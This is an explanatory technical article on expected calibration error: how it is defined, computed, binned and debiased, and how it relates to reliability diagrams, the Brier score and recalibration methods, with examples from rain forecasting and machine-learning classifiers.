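# Expected Calibration Error and Its Use Across Domains and Systems

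## Scores, outcomes and what it means for them to agree

Calibration is the agreement between the probabilities that a forecaster or computer system assigns to outcomes and how often those outcomes occur. Expected calibration error (ECE) is the average gap between those probabilities and frequencies. Meteorologists worked out most of the underlying ideas in the twentieth century to check rain forecasts. Machine-learning researchers later adopted them to check classifiers, which are programs that sort inputs into categories.

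Suppose a forecaster announces an 80% chance of rain for tomorrow, and tomorrow stays dry. That doesn't make the forecast wrong, since an 80% chance allows for dry days. Testing her forecasts requires a long record of days for which she announced 80%. If it rained on about 80% of those days, her stated probability agrees with the outcomes. The same test works for an image classifier that labels a photograph "heron" with a probability of 0.8. *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (Guo, Pleiss et al., 2017) gives the standard example of 100 predictions, each with a confidence of 0.8, of which 80 should be correct.

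A *score*, written S, is the number a system assigns to a case before anyone knows the outcome. The *outcome*, Y, is whatever one compares the score with. Here it is 1 if rain fell (or the label was right) and 0 if not, though it can also be a number on a longer scale, such as a human rating. The *calibration curve* gives the average outcome among all cases that received a particular score s:

$$c(s) = E[Y \mid S = s]$$

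When outcomes are 0 or 1, that average is the fraction of outcomes that are 1. Scores are *calibrated* when c(s) = s for every score s the system uses.

This definition does not require a "true" probability of rain for a particular Tuesday. The statistician A. P. Dawid, in *The Well-Calibrated Bayesian* (1982), considered this an advantage because he doubted that forecasters could agree on which past days were similar enough to define such a probability. He also pointed out that calibration is a weak requirement. A forecaster who knows that it rains on 30% of days in the long run can be calibrated by forecasting 30% every day, even though those forecasts are almost useless.

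### Drawing and reading a reliability diagram

A reliability diagram plots the calibration curve, with the score on the horizontal axis and the observed frequency on the vertical. If a system uses only a few distinct scores (0, 0.1, 0.2 and so on), each score gets its own point. Most classifiers give nearly every case a different score, so the cases have to be grouped. The usual method, described in *Estimating Expected Calibration Errors* (Posocco and Bonnefoy, 2021), is to divide the range from 0 to 1 into bins of equal width, assign each case to the bin that contains its score, and plot each bin's share of positive outcomes against its average score. If the scores are calibrated, the points lie on the diagonal, apart from noise.

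An early set of numbers of this kind comes from the US Weather Bureau. Brier (1950), in *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability*, grouped 85 rain forecasts into five bands:

| Forecast probability of rain | Observed frequency of rain |
|---|---|
| 0.00–0.19 | 0.07 |
| 0.20–0.39 | 0.10 |
| 0.40–0.59 | 0.29 |
| 0.60–0.79 | 0.40 |
| 0.80–1.00 | 0.50 |

Four of the five points lie clearly below the diagonal, so the scores were too high. The gap is largest for forecasts of 80% or more, as it rained after only half of them. Rain was still more frequent after higher forecasts, so the forecaster had some skill, and Brier concluded that the forecaster should adjust his scale. A point above the diagonal means that the scores are too low. *Obtaining Well Calibrated Probabilities Using Bayesian Binning* (Pakdaman Naeini, Cooper and Hauskrecht, 2015) gives a hypothetical curve in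 which cases with a score of 0.5 turn out positive 57% of the time.

Overconfidence looks different depending on the score. If the score is a system's confidence in its own answer, overconfidence appears as a curve below the diagonal. Guo and colleagues plotted this curve for two image classifiers on CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 categories. The curve for LeNet, an older 5-layer network, was close to the diagonal, while the curve for a 110-layer ResNet was well below it, even though the ResNet got more answers right.

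If the score is the probability of an event such as rain, then 5% and 95% are both confident forecasts. Overconfidence makes the curve flatter than the diagonal. For example, it might rain on 15% of the days marked 5% and on 85% of the days marked 95%. Underconfidence makes the curve steeper than the diagonal. Brier's forecaster mainly made a different error, overestimating the chance of rain at nearly every level.

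Real forecasts are often well calibrated over one range of probabilities and poorly calibrated over another. Bickel and Kim (2008) found in *Verification of The Weather Channel Probability of Precipitation Forecasts* that near-term forecasts were well calibrated between 0.4 and 0.9, but not below 0.3 or above 0.9.

The diagram alone does not show how many cases are behind each point, so careful authors print a histogram of the scores underneath. The choice of bins can also change the diagram. In *Stable reliability diagrams for probabilistic classifiers*, Dimitriadis, Gneiting and Jordan (2021) drew the diagram for one rainy season of rain forecasts in Niamey, Niger, using 9, 10 and 11 equal bins, and the three versions differed drastically.

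### Putting cases in order is a different skill

Many uses of a score depend only on how it ranks cases. A clinic that can scan ten patients this week needs to know which ten are most at risk, and it would choose the same ten whether their scores were 0.9 or 0.09, provided the ranking was the same.

Squaring every score in a calibrated set of rain forecasts keeps the days in the same order, because squaring is strictly increasing between 0 and 1. But days that were scored 0.8 are now scored 0.64, and it still rains on 80% of them, so the scores are no longer calibrated. Any strictly increasing change to the scores preserves their order, but almost any such change ruins their calibration.

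The usual measure of ordering is the AUC (area under the ROC curve), the chance that a randomly chosen positive case has a higher score than a randomly chosen negative one. Pakdaman Naeini and colleagues trained a support vector machine on simulated data that suited it. It ordered the cases almost perfectly (AUC 1.00) and was 99% accurate, but its ECE was 0.14. Dawid's forecaster, who gives 30% every day, is perfectly calibrated but cannot tell one day from another.

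### The Brier score

Brier wanted a way to grade forecasts that would not tempt forecasters to announce something other than what they believed. His proposal, in the form now common for yes-or-no events, is the average squared difference between score and outcome:

$$BS = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}(s_i - y_i)^2$$

Zero is perfect and 1 is the worst possible. (Brier summed the squares over both "rain" and "no rain", so his own figures run from 0 to 2.) To see why honesty pays, suppose the forecaster believes that rain has probability p and announces s. The score she should expect is

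$$p(1-s)^2 + (1-p)s^2 = (s-p)^2 + p(1-p)$$

She can't control the second term, and the first is smallest when s = p. Statisticians call a scoring rule with this property *proper*.

The Brier score rewards calibration and the ability to tell cases apart, both at once. The meteorologist Allan Murphy separated them in *A New Vector Partition of the Probability Score* (1973). In the notation used here, with ȳ for the overall frequency of the event, his split reads

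$$BS = \underbrace{E[(S - c(S))^2]}_{\text{reliability}} - \underbrace{E[(c(S) - \bar{y})^2]}_{\text{resolution}} + \underbrace{\bar{y}(1-\bar{y})}_{\text{uncertainty}}$$

The reliability term is the average squared distance between the scores and the calibration curve, and is closely related to ECE. Despite its name, lower is better. Resolution measures how far the curve departs from the overall frequency, and therefore how well the scores separate wet days from dry ones. Uncertainty depends only on the weather. The forecaster with the constant 30% has zero reliability error and zero resolution, so her Brier score equals the uncertainty term.

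The split matters in practice because statistical correction after the fact can always fix reliability in principle but cannot improve resolution, as the forecast verification specialists Zhu and Ebert note. *Machine learning prediction of deep vein thrombosis before staged surgery*, for example, describes a model that estimates the risk of a blood clot in patients with leg and ankle fractures. Recalibrating its scores left the AUC unchanged and lowered the Brier score from 0.135 to 0.116. Recalibration does not change resolution or uncertainty if scores that were different stay different, so the improvement should come entirely from better calibration.

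### Three common recalibration maps

A *recalibration map* is a function fitted on cases with known outcomes and then applied to raw scores. The idea dates back at least to a 1958 paper by the statistician David Cox. In Dawid's version, if it rains on 20% of the days for which a forecaster gives a 30% chance of rain, the listener should treat a 30% forecast as 20%.

Two of the three common maps work on the *logit* z, the number a classifier computes before its last step converts it to a probability. For a yes-or-no event, z = log(s/(1 − s)), the logarithm of the odds, and σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)) converts z back to the probability s.

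*Temperature scaling* divides the logit z by one fitted number T, the temperature, to give a new score s′ = σ(z/T). With T = 2, a score of 0.9 (odds of 9 to 1) becomes 0.75 (3 to 1), a score of 0.1 becomes 0.25, and 0.5 stays the same. A temperature above 1 therefore corrects overconfidence by pulling scores towards 0.5. With many categories, one divides all the logits by the same T, and the top category stays on top. Mattei and Loureiro (2026), in *The Well-Tempered Classifier*, proved that no other linear rescaling of the logits preserves the top category in this way. They also warn that if the classifier makes no mistakes on the cases used for fitting, perhaps because there were too few of them, the best-fitting temperature is zero, which makes the rescaled classifier fully certain of every prediction.

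*Platt scaling* adds a shift, b: s′ = σ(az + b). *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (2026) points out that temperature scaling is the special case with b = 0. Brier's forecaster needed the shift because it rained only 29% of the time when he forecast around 50%, and temperature scaling leaves a score of 0.5 unchanged.

*Isotonic regression* fits the non-decreasing function f that minimizes the squared error Σ(f(s_i) − y_i)², without assuming a formula for f. The result is a step function. Cases on the same step receive the same new score, so some of the ordering can be lost. Dimitriadis and colleagues use the same step function to draw reliability diagrams, so they don't have to choose bins.

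None of the three methods is best everywhere. On the support vector machine that ordered the cases perfectly, isotonic regression cut the ECE from 0.14 to 0.00, while Platt scaling left it nearly unchanged at 0.15, presumably because the distortion did not have the S-shape that Platt's formula assumes. Pakdaman Naeini and colleagues then repeated the test with a version of the classifier that ordered the cases no better than chance (AUC 0.50), and isotonic regression raised the ECE from 0.28 to 0.35. Isotonic regression assumes only that higher scores go with more positive outcomes, which was not true of that classifier.

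### From weather forecasts to neural networks

By the time Dawid wrote, US weather forecasters had been issuing rain probabilities for years, and he could cite a 1977 study by Murphy and Robert Winkler which found that experienced forecasters were, on the whole, well calibrated. Dawid proved that a forecaster who obeys the laws of probability, and who learns each day's result before making the next forecast, must be certain that he will be calibrated in the long run, whatever his record so far. He thought that no realistic forecaster would believe this, and he saw it as a problem for the theory of rational belief. The practical lesson is to check forecasts against the record rather than rely on the forecaster's own opinion of them.

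Pakdaman Naeini and colleagues introduced the measure to machine learning in 2015 under the name expected calibration error (ECE), and Guo and colleagues popularized it two years later. They measured a range of image and text classifiers, most of which had an ECE between 4% and 10%, and showed that temperature scaling removed most of it. For a 110-layer ResNet on CIFAR-100, temperature scaling reduced ECE from 16.53% to 1.26%. Isotonic regression reduced it to 4.99%, while a map that fitted a full matrix of weights raised it to 25.49%. The increase is unsurprising, because with 100 categories such a map has 10,100 parameters, and there were only 5,000 images to fit them on.

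These figures describe networks of the mid-2010s, as does the claim that modern networks are overconfident. Temperature scaling has lasted, and the standard Python library scikit-learn now includes it. Guo and colleagues knew of no earlier use of temperature for calibration, but Mattei and Loureiro trace it to Cox's paper, which used it to test whether probabilities "vary too much". Mattei and Loureiro report a different pattern for language models, whose calibration is fairly good after the first stage of training, on large amounts of text, but may worsen with later reinforcement learning and step-by-step reasoning.

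### Which score, which outcome, over which population

A calibration figure means little until one knows what went into it, and there are three choices to make.

Most systems produce several scores, so the first step is to choose which to check. For a classifier with many categories, Posocco and Bonnefoy distinguish between checking the probability of the category it picked, checking the probability of one fixed category, checking each category separately and averaging the results, and checking the whole list of probabilities at once, which almost nobody does, for practical reasons. A system can pass one of these tests and fail another. With language models, one can check the probability of the next word or the probability that an answer is right.

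Calibration also depends on how the outcome is defined. In *Comparing NWS PoP Forecasts to Third-Party Providers*, Bickel, Floehr and Kim (2011) analysed almost 13 million US rain forecasts from three providers. Two providers forecast measurable rain within a 12-hour window, and the third within a 24-hour window. At the same weather stations, in the cooler half of the year, it rained in about 22% of the 12-hour windows and 31% of the 24-hour windows. A constant forecast of 31% would therefore be calibrated for the 24-hour definition but about 9 percentage points too high for the 12-hour one.

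The population is the easiest part to overlook. The third provider's next-day forecasts were too low by an average of 3 percentage points in the cooler months and 6.4 in the warmer ones, so its calibration depends on which months are included. Pooling groups can also hide errors entirely, because overestimates in a group where a disease is rare can cancel underestimates in one where it is common. For this reason, *Domain-generalizable oral cancer classification*, a study of tissue images from several hospitals, computes calibration separately for each held-out group. Dawid made the same point about rain forecasts. If wet days tend to follow wet days, a forecaster who always announces the long-run frequency of rain is calibrated over the whole year but badly miscalibrated over the days that follow rain.

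The definition c(s) = E[Y | S = s] applies beyond the examples of rain and heron photographs. If Y is a human rating and S is the grade from an automatic grading program, then c(s) is the average human rating of the texts to which the program gave grade s. The same formula can give a different curve for a different population, so a map fitted on last year's cases can be wrong for this year's.

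## Computing expected calibration error

The calibration curve gives a gap at every score, namely the distance between s and c(s). Expected calibration error is the average of these gaps, with each score counting as often as the system gives it:

$$ECE = E\,\bigl|\,E[Y \mid S] - S\,\bigr|$$

The inner expectation is the calibration curve at the score S, and the outer one averages over all cases. *Noisy-Label Calibration with Multiple Unreliable Labels* (Hanada and Futami, 2026) defines ECE in this form. If the scores are probabilities, ECE ranges from 0 for calibrated scores to 1 for a system that is always certain and always wrong.

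The true calibration curve is unknown, so researchers must estimate ECE from a sample, usually with the same kind of bins as in a reliability diagram. In *Mitigating Bias in Calibration Error Estimation*, Roelofs, Cain and colleagues (2022) prefer to read the first E in ECE as "estimated", because the binned figure comes from a sample and is not a true expectation.

### The binned estimate

1. Collect n cases with known outcomes that played no part in training the system or fitting a recalibration map.
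2. Divide the range from 0 to 1 into bins. Roelofs and colleagues call 15 bins of equal width the most popular choice. The main alternative is bins that hold equal numbers of cases.
3. Put each case in the bin that contains its score.
4. In each bin, average the scores and average the outcomes.
5. Take the absolute difference between the two averages and multiply it by the bin's share of the cases.
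6. Add up the results. Empty bins add nothing.

With n_b cases in bin b, an average score of s̄_b and an average outcome of ȳ_b, this gives

$$\widehat{ECE} = \sum_b \frac{n_b}{n}\,\bigl|\bar{s}_b - \bar{y}_b\bigr|$$

Step 4 uses the average score in each bin, not the bin's midpoint. *Classifier Calibration* (Silva Filho, Song and colleagues, 2021) shows why with a system that gives only the scores 0 and 1 and is always right. With two bins, the midpoints are 0.25 and 0.75, so using them would give this perfect system a calibration error of 0.25.

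Suppose a question-answering system gives 1,000 answers, each with a score for the chance that the answer is right. Five bins of equal width might look like this:

| Bin | Answers | Mean score | Share correct | Score minus outcome | Contribution to ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0–0.2 | 100 | 0.10 | 0.12 | −0.02 | 0.002 |
| 0.2–0.4 | 150 | 0.30 | 0.28 | +0.02 | 0.003 |
| 0.4–0.6 | 200 | 0.50 | 0.42 | +0.08 | 0.016 |
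| 0.6–0.8 | 250 | 0.70 | 0.58 | +0.12 | 0.030 |
| 0.8–1 | 300 | 0.92 | 0.80 | +0.12 | 0.036 |
| All | 1,000 | 0.606 | 0.523 | +0.083 | **0.087** |

The binned ECE is 0.087, so the scores are off by almost 9 percentage points on average. About three quarters of that comes from the top two bins, which have the largest gaps and the most answers.

The figure is only an approximation: opposite errors within a bin cancel, which lowers it, while noise in small bins raises it.

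### The signed mean gap

The bottom row of the table gives a simpler measure, the average score minus the average outcome, which is 0.606 − 0.523 = 0.083. Unlike ECE, it needs no bins, and its sign shows the direction of the error. The difference is positive here, so the system is overconfident overall.

ECE is never smaller than the absolute value of this signed mean gap. The proof takes two lines:

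$$\bigl|E[S] - E[Y]\bigr| = \bigl|E[S - c(S)]\bigr|$$
$$\le E\,\bigl|S - c(S)\bigr| = ECE$$

The first line holds because averaging the calibration curve over all cases gives the overall average outcome. The second holds because the absolute value of an average can't exceed the average of the absolute values. The same argument works for binned ECE, with sums over bins in place of expectations.

The signed gap can be zero while ECE is large. Suppose ten cases have a score of 0.9, ten have a score of 0.1, and five in each group turn out positive. The average score and the average outcome are both 0.5, so the signed gap is zero. But every score differs from its group's positive rate by 0.4, so ECE is 0.4. The scores don't separate positive cases from negative ones, and someone who checked only the averages would miss this.

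ECE and the signed gap are worth reporting together because they separate overestimates from underestimates. ECE is the sum of the two, and the signed gap is the overestimates minus the underestimates. In the table, overestimates contribute (0.087 + 0.083)/2 = 0.085 and underestimates contribute (0.087 − 0.083)/2 = 0.002, all of it from the lowest bin. *A comprehensive review of classifier probability calibration metrics* (Lane, 2025) subtracts in the other direction, so its negative values mean overconfidence. The expected deviation, which measures how far an automatic metric overrates or underrates one system, is also a signed gap.

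The absolute value of the signed gap is binned ECE with one bin. Merging bins moves the estimate towards that value. If the two lowest bins in the table are merged, their errors of −0.02 and +0.02 mostly cancel, and ECE falls from 0.087 to 0.083.

### Absolute, squared or maximum gap

ECE averages absolute gaps, so a gap of 0.10 on all cases counts the same as a gap of 0.20 on half of them. Two common variants treat large gaps differently. The root-mean-square version squares the gaps, averages them and takes the square root. Kumar, Liang and Ma (2019), in *Verified Uncertainty Calibration*, call this version simply the "calibration error". The maximum calibration error is the largest gap in any bin. All three belong to one family,

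$$\Bigl(E\,\bigl|S - c(S)\bigr|^p\Bigr)^{1/p}$$

with p = 1 for ECE, p = 2 for the root-mean-square version and p → ∞ for the maximum. The value can only stay the same or rise as p rises. In the five-bin example the average squared gap is 0.0093, so the root-mean-square version is 0.096, and the maximum is 0.12. The three are close because most answers are in bins with similar gaps.

They can be much further apart. Compare a system that is off by 0.05 on every case with one that is off by 0.50 on a tenth of its cases and calibrated on the rest:

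| | ECE | Root-mean-square | Maximum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Off by 0.05 everywhere | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| Off by 0.50 on a tenth of cases | 0.05 | 0.16 | 0.50 |

ECE suits someone who wants the typical error of a score. Roelofs and colleagues chose squared gaps for their experiments because extremely poor calibration tends to do more harm in applications. The square of the root-mean-square version of ECE is the reliability term in Murphy's decomposition of the Brier score.

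Guo and colleagues suggest the maximum for high-risk uses, where the worst case matters most. In practice it is fragile because it ignores how many cases are in the bin. If the lowest bin in the example had held one answer instead of 100, and that answer had scored 0.10 and been right, the maximum would have risen to 0.90. The same answer would have added only 0.001 to ECE. A maximum is hard to interpret without the number of cases in its bin.

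### More than two classes

A classifier with K classes gives each case K scores that add up to 1. There are three standard ways to compute ECE from these scores, and each measures a different aspect of calibration.

*Top-label ECE*, also called confidence ECE, uses only the highest score on each list, and the outcome is 1 if the system's chosen class is correct. It measures, for example, whether answers given with 80% confidence are right 80% of the time. In papers, "ECE" without further detail usually refers to this version.

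*Class-wise ECE* treats each class as its own yes-or-no problem, computes an ECE for each one, and averages the K results. It measures whether 10% of the cases given a 10% score for cancer are in fact cancer, and does the same for every other score and diagnosis, including diagnoses that weren't the system's first choice. Kumar and colleagues imagine a patient whose scores are 50% for a benign tumour, 10% for an aggressive cancer and 40% for a long list of other conditions. The 10% matters to her, but top-label ECE leaves it out.

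*Full multiclass ECE* compares the whole list with the class frequencies among cases that received that same list:

$$E\Bigl[\tfrac{1}{2}\sum_{k=1}^{K}\bigl|P(Y=k \mid S_1,\dots,S_K) - S_k\bigr|\Bigr]$$

This version shows whether one can use the entire list as probabilities, for example to weigh the consequences of several possible outcomes at once. Some authors leave out the ½, which doubles the result.

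The three versions of ECE can give different values for the same predictions. For 30 cases in three classes, with five bins, Silva Filho and colleagues get a top-label ECE of 0.21 and a class-wise ECE of 0.18. Vaicenavicius, Widmann and colleagues (2019), in *Evaluating model calibration in classification*, constructed a classifier that outputs six different lists of class probabilities equally often. One list is (0.1, 0.6, 0.3), but the true class frequencies for that list are (0, 0.7, 0.3). All six lists are wrong, and full multiclass ECE is 0.1. Top-label and class-wise ECE are both zero, because the errors cancel across top scores alone and within each single class.

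*Top-label calibration and multiclass-to-binary reductions* (Gupta and Ramdas, 2021) illustrates a further weakness of top-label ECE with a diagnostic system. The system diagnoses half its patients with disease 1 and the other half with disease 2, always with a score of 0.6. The first diagnosis is right 20% of the time and the second is always right. Overall the system is right 60% of the time, so its top-label ECE is zero, even though the score is 0.4 too high for the first diagnosis and 0.4 too low for the second. Gupta and Ramdas therefore group cases by predicted class as well as by score, which gives an ECE of 0.4. On CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten categories, this stricter figure was often two to three times the ordinary one. Confusingly, they use the name "top-label" only for the stricter version.

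Top-label ECE can also be zero for miscalibrated forecasts when there are only two classes, although both Vaicenavicius and colleagues and Silva Filho and colleagues describe the three kinds of calibration as equivalent in that case. Suppose a forecaster gives a 70% chance of rain on half of all days and a 30% chance on the other half, and it rains on 80% of the first group and 40% of the second. Her rain forecasts are too low by 0.1 in both groups. But top-label ECE uses only her confidence in the outcome she considers more likely. That confidence is always 70%, and she is right on 80% of the first group and 60% of the second, which averages to 70%, so her top-label ECE is zero.

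Class-wise ECE is hard to interpret when there are many classes, because most scores are close to zero and so are the gaps between scores and outcome frequencies. For each case, the absolute differences between the K scores and the K outcomes (one 1 and the rest 0) add up to at most 2. Class-wise ECE averages over the K classes, so it can't exceed 2/K. With 100 classes the limit is 0.02, so a value of 0.01 looks excellent but is half the maximum.

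Full multiclass ECE is the most demanding version and the least practical. There are 92,378 ways to divide a probability of 1 among ten classes in steps of 0.1, so most bins would be empty in any test set of ordinary size. *V-ECE* (2026) avoids bins by training a second classifier to predict the outcome from the full list of scores, so the estimate depends on how good that classifier is.

### What to report with the number

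Two people can compute ECE correctly from the same predictions and get different answers. To make a figure reproducible, a paper has to state:

- the version: top-label, class-wise or full multiclass, and absolute, root-mean-square or maximum gap;
- the bins: how many, whether they have equal widths or equal counts, and which bin takes a score that falls exactly on an edge;
- the sample size, in total and preferably per bin;
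- how the system produced the score, including any recalibration and the data used for it;
- how the outcome was labelled, and by whom.

An abbreviation alone doesn't identify which error was computed, because researchers use the same abbreviation for different errors. Guo and colleagues use "MCE" for the maximum gap, while Kumar and colleagues use it for the class-wise ("marginal") error. Kumar and colleagues use "TCE" for the top-label error, while Roelofs and colleagues use it for the "true calibration error".

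In a small sample, ECE can even depend on which bin includes a score that falls exactly on an edge. *Understanding Model Calibration* (Pavlovic, 2025) computes a top-label ECE of 0.10 for nine predictions with five bins. With ten bins, the same nine predictions give 0.18 if a score of exactly 0.70 goes into the lower bin, as in Guo and colleagues' definition, and 0.24 if it goes into the upper bin, as in Gupta and Ramdas's.

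The effect is usually smaller in real test sets than in this nine-case example. *Recalibrating a Typed-Decision Model in an Afternoon* (2026) tries five binning rules on about a thousand items. The average ECE of the model's original scores ranges from 0.133 to 0.156 across the rules, but temperature scaling is always best, isotonic regression second and the original scores last. *Rethinking Post-Hoc Calibration in Semantic Segmentation* (2026), which uses 50 bins for its main ECE figures, also finds the ranking of methods stable between 20 and 50 bins. So it seems safer to compare methods within one paper than to compare ECE figures from papers that use different bins.

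The way a system produces its confidence scores can make ECE more sensitive to the choice of bins. A language model's confidence may be a probability computed from its output or a number the model writes when asked how sure it is. *Rescaling confidence* (2026) studies the second kind and reports that GPT-5.2, asked for a number from 0 to 100 on the multiple-choice test MMLU, mostly gave values such as 90, 95 and 100. Because so many answers share a few values, moving a bin edge can shift many of them into another bin at once, and ECE differed by up to about 13% between 10 and 20 bins.

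Errors in the labels are a more serious problem, because collecting more cases does not reduce the bias they cause. Suppose a system's scores of 0.9 are calibrated, but the annotator mislabels 10% of positive cases and 10% of negative ones. The observed frequency of positives will be 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82, and the system will look overconfident by 0.08 however large the sample. Hanada and Futami show that a majority vote among several annotators may not remove this bias. They propose a correction that works if each annotator's error rates are known or can be estimated, and do not depend on the score.

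An easier check is to recompute ECE on the cases where a second labeller agrees with the first. *Recalibrating a Typed-Decision Model in an Afternoon*, whose labels come from a language model, does this with a second language model. The two agreed on 1,028 of 1,065 items, and ECE was 0.138 on those, against 0.143 on all 1,065. The small difference suggests that the disputed items have little effect on ECE, though this check can't detect mistakes that both models make.

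Sometimes there is no single correct label. If six of ten people see a cat in a blurry photograph and four see a dog, a majority vote records the outcome "cat" as 1, while the share of votes records it as 0.6. A system that gives "cat" a score of 0.6 matches the share exactly but is 0.4 away from the majority vote. Pavlovic notes that more and more researchers use the share.

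## Choosing an estimator and enough data

Noise raises binned ECE, so even a perfectly calibrated system gets a positive value. Gaps of opposite sign within a bin cancel, which lowers it. Using more bins reduces this cancelling but leaves fewer cases in each bin, which increases the noise. Most of the alternatives below are attempts to avoid this trade-off, but none avoids it completely.

### The noise floor

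A perfectly calibrated system has a true ECE of zero, but its estimated ECE is usually positive on a finite sample. Suppose someone tests such a system on 1,000 cases that fall evenly into 15 bins, with outcome frequencies near 0.5. Each bin holds about 67 cases, so its share of positives varies around the true frequency with a standard deviation of √(0.25/67) ≈ 0.061. The average size of a normally distributed error is √(2/π), or about 0.8, times its standard deviation. The expected gap between predicted and observed frequency in each bin is therefore about 0.049. ECE averages these gaps, so its expected value is also about 0.049. With 10,000 cases it is still about 0.015.

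For B equally filled bins, n cases and frequencies near p, the same calculation gives

$$\text{noise floor} \approx 0.8\,\sqrt{p(1-p)}\,\sqrt{B/n}$$

| Cases | 5 bins | 15 bins | 50 bins |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.028 | 0.049 | 0.089 |
| 10,000 | 0.009 | 0.015 | 0.028 |
| 100,000 | 0.003 | 0.005 | 0.009 |

These figures are for frequencies near 0.5, and they are 40% lower near 0.1 or 0.9. In either case, an ECE of 0.04 from 1,000 cases and 15 bins may be mostly noise.

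*A Ranking Approach for Measuring Calibration* (Chatterjee and Barber, 2026) shows that if calibrated scores are spread evenly from 0 to 1, binned squared ECE with B equal bins and n cases has an expected value of almost exactly B/(6n). For 15 bins and 1,000 cases, that is 0.0025, or a root-mean-square gap of 0.05.

Roelofs and colleagues found the same effect with realistic scores. They simulated a perfectly calibrated model whose confidence scores followed those of a 110-layer ResNet, drew a million samples of 200 cases each, and got systematically large estimates of calibration error. They also found that the upward bias grows as the true error shrinks. Tests of a recalibration map therefore understate the improvement, because the estimated error is inflated more after recalibration than before.

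A similar simulation gives the noise floor for any set of scores and any estimator in this section. Each repetition keeps the scores, replaces each outcome with a random one that is positive with probability equal to the score, and computes ECE. The average over a thousand repetitions is the ECE to expect from a calibrated system, and an observed ECE above 95% of the simulated values is reasonable evidence of miscalibration.

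### How many bins, and where to put the edges

Opposite errors within a bin can cancel, which is easy to miss because the ECE value doesn't show it. Suppose half the cases in a bin have a score of 0.65 and turn out positive 75% of the time, while the other half have a score of 0.75 and turn out positive 65% of the time. Every score is off by 0.10, but the average score and the average outcome are both 0.70, so the bin adds nothing to ECE. Kumar and colleagues proved that with unlimited data, binned ECE can be too low but never too high. With a finite sample, it can err in either direction.

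The best number of bins, B, therefore grows with the sample size, n. In Hanada and Futami's error bound, if the gap between curve and diagonal changes smoothly with the score, the error from cancelling is at most proportional to the bin width, 1/B, and the error from noise is proportional to √(B/n). More bins reduce the first error but increase the second, and the two balance when B is proportional to n^(1/3). Taking B = n^(1/3) gives 10 bins for 1,000 cases, about 22 for 10,000 and about 46 for 100,000. The total error then falls only as n^(−1/3), so halving it takes eight times as many cases. Posocco and Bonnefoy tried a popular alternative, B = √n, which gives 100 bins for 10,000 cases, and concluded that it adds bins slightly too fast.

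The next choice is between equal-width bins and equal-mass bins, which each hold the same number of cases. Image classifiers are often very confident, so with equal-width bins most cases fall in the top bin and only a handful in the others. Roelofs and colleagues simulated data modelled on three image collections and found that equal-mass bins gave less bias than equal-width bins for every binning estimator they tried. The advantage was smaller on ImageNet, where the scores were less bunched.

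Posocco and Bonnefoy got a different result in tests on 30 to 500 cases, where equal-mass bins on their own did worse than equal-width bins. The two findings are compatible because the studies measured different things. Roelofs and colleagues measured *bias*, the average error over many samples. They set aside *variance*, the spread from one sample to the next, because researchers can estimate it by resampling but can't observe bias. Posocco and Bonnefoy measured the 95th percentile of the error, which depends on both. They attribute the poorer result of equal-mass bins to the extra variance that comes from bin edges moving with the data. Letting each case count partly towards the two nearest bins improved both kinds of binning.

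Roelofs and colleagues also proposed a way to choose the number of bins automatically, the *monotonic sweep*. It starts with two equal-mass bins and adds one at a time as long as the observed frequency never falls from one bin to the next. When it does fall, the method goes back to the previous number of bins. The idea is that higher scores should mean more positive outcomes, so a drop is probably noise from bins that are too small.

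In their simulations, the sweep had the lowest bias overall. They also used the sweep and ordinary binned ECE to pick the best of three recalibration methods for each of ten image classifiers. The sweep's pick matched that of a reference calculation for seven classifiers, and binned ECE's pick matched for three. *Human-Alignment, Calibration, and Activation Patterns in Large Language Model Uncertainty* (2026) uses the sweep for all its calibration measurements. The sweep's weakness is that it assumes a rising curve. If the true curve falls somewhere, the sweep tends to stop at a few wide bins, where errors in opposite directions cancel and hide part of the miscalibration.

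### Subtracting the noise

For squared gaps, one can estimate the noise and take it out. The expected squared gap in a bin is the true squared gap plus the variance of the observed frequency, so the debiased estimator, which Kumar and colleagues brought into machine learning, subtracts an estimate of that variance:

$$\sum_b \frac{n_b}{n}\,\bigl(d_b^2-v_b\bigr)$$

Here d_b is the gap between the average score and the average outcome in bin b, and v_b = ȳ_b(1 − ȳ_b)/(n_b − 1) is the estimated variance.

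For example, a bin with 67 cases, an average score of 0.50 and a positive share of 0.56 has a squared gap of 0.0036 and an estimated variance of 0.0037, so it contributes roughly zero. A six-point gap in a bin of that size is about what chance produces. The total can be slightly negative, in which case most people report zero.

Debiasing doesn't prevent cancelling, and this formula doesn't work for absolute gaps. Roelofs and colleagues found that the debiased estimator was less biased than the sweep for perfectly calibrated models but more biased for realistic, miscalibrated ones. They recommend equal-mass bins for this estimator too.

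Chatterjee and Barber's ranking approach, from September 2026, needs no bins at all. One sorts the cases by score, takes each case's residual (outcome minus score), multiplies it by the residual of the next case in the order, and averages:

$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n-1}\bigl(y_{(i)}-s_{(i)}\bigr)\bigl(y_{(i+1)}-s_{(i+1)}\bigr)$$

For example, suppose cases with a score of 0.8 turn out positive 60% of the time. The residual is 0.2 for a positive case and −0.8 for a negative one, which averages to −0.2. Squaring a single residual gives 0.28 on average, of which 0.24 is noise. Multiplying the residuals of two independent cases gives (−0.2)² = 0.04 on average, which is the squared gap between the score and the positive rate. Neighbours in the sorted list have almost the same score, so they can serve as the two cases.

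The expected value of this ranking estimate never exceeds the true squared ECE. It falls short by at most (V + 1)/n, where V is the total up-and-down movement of the gap between the calibration curve and the diagonal. In Chatterjee and Barber's example, the gap is always 0.2 in size but changes sign about 50 times across the range of scores. The true squared ECE is 0.04. A ten-bin estimate would be at most 0.016 even with unlimited data, while the ranking estimate from 10,000 cases has an expected value of at least 0.038.

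Few real systems are likely to have such a jagged curve, but the method also did well on ordinary classifiers. Chatterjee and Barber compared the estimators on four pretrained classifiers that predict whether an Amazon review is positive, using samples of 100 to 10,000 reviews. On average, the ranking estimates were closer than the binned ones to a reference value computed from 50,000 reviews. The binned results depended heavily on the number of bins, and no single rule for choosing that number suited all four classifiers.

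Those are averages over 100 repetitions, so they show low bias but give little indication of how far off a single estimate might be. Chatterjee and Barber's test for perfect calibration gives an idea of the spread. With 10,000 scores spread evenly from 0 to 1, its large-sample version rejects calibration at the 5% level only if the estimate exceeds about 0.003, which corresponds to a root-mean-square gap of 5.5 percentage points. If the calibration curve is smooth, a method that pools many similar cases should detect much smaller errors.

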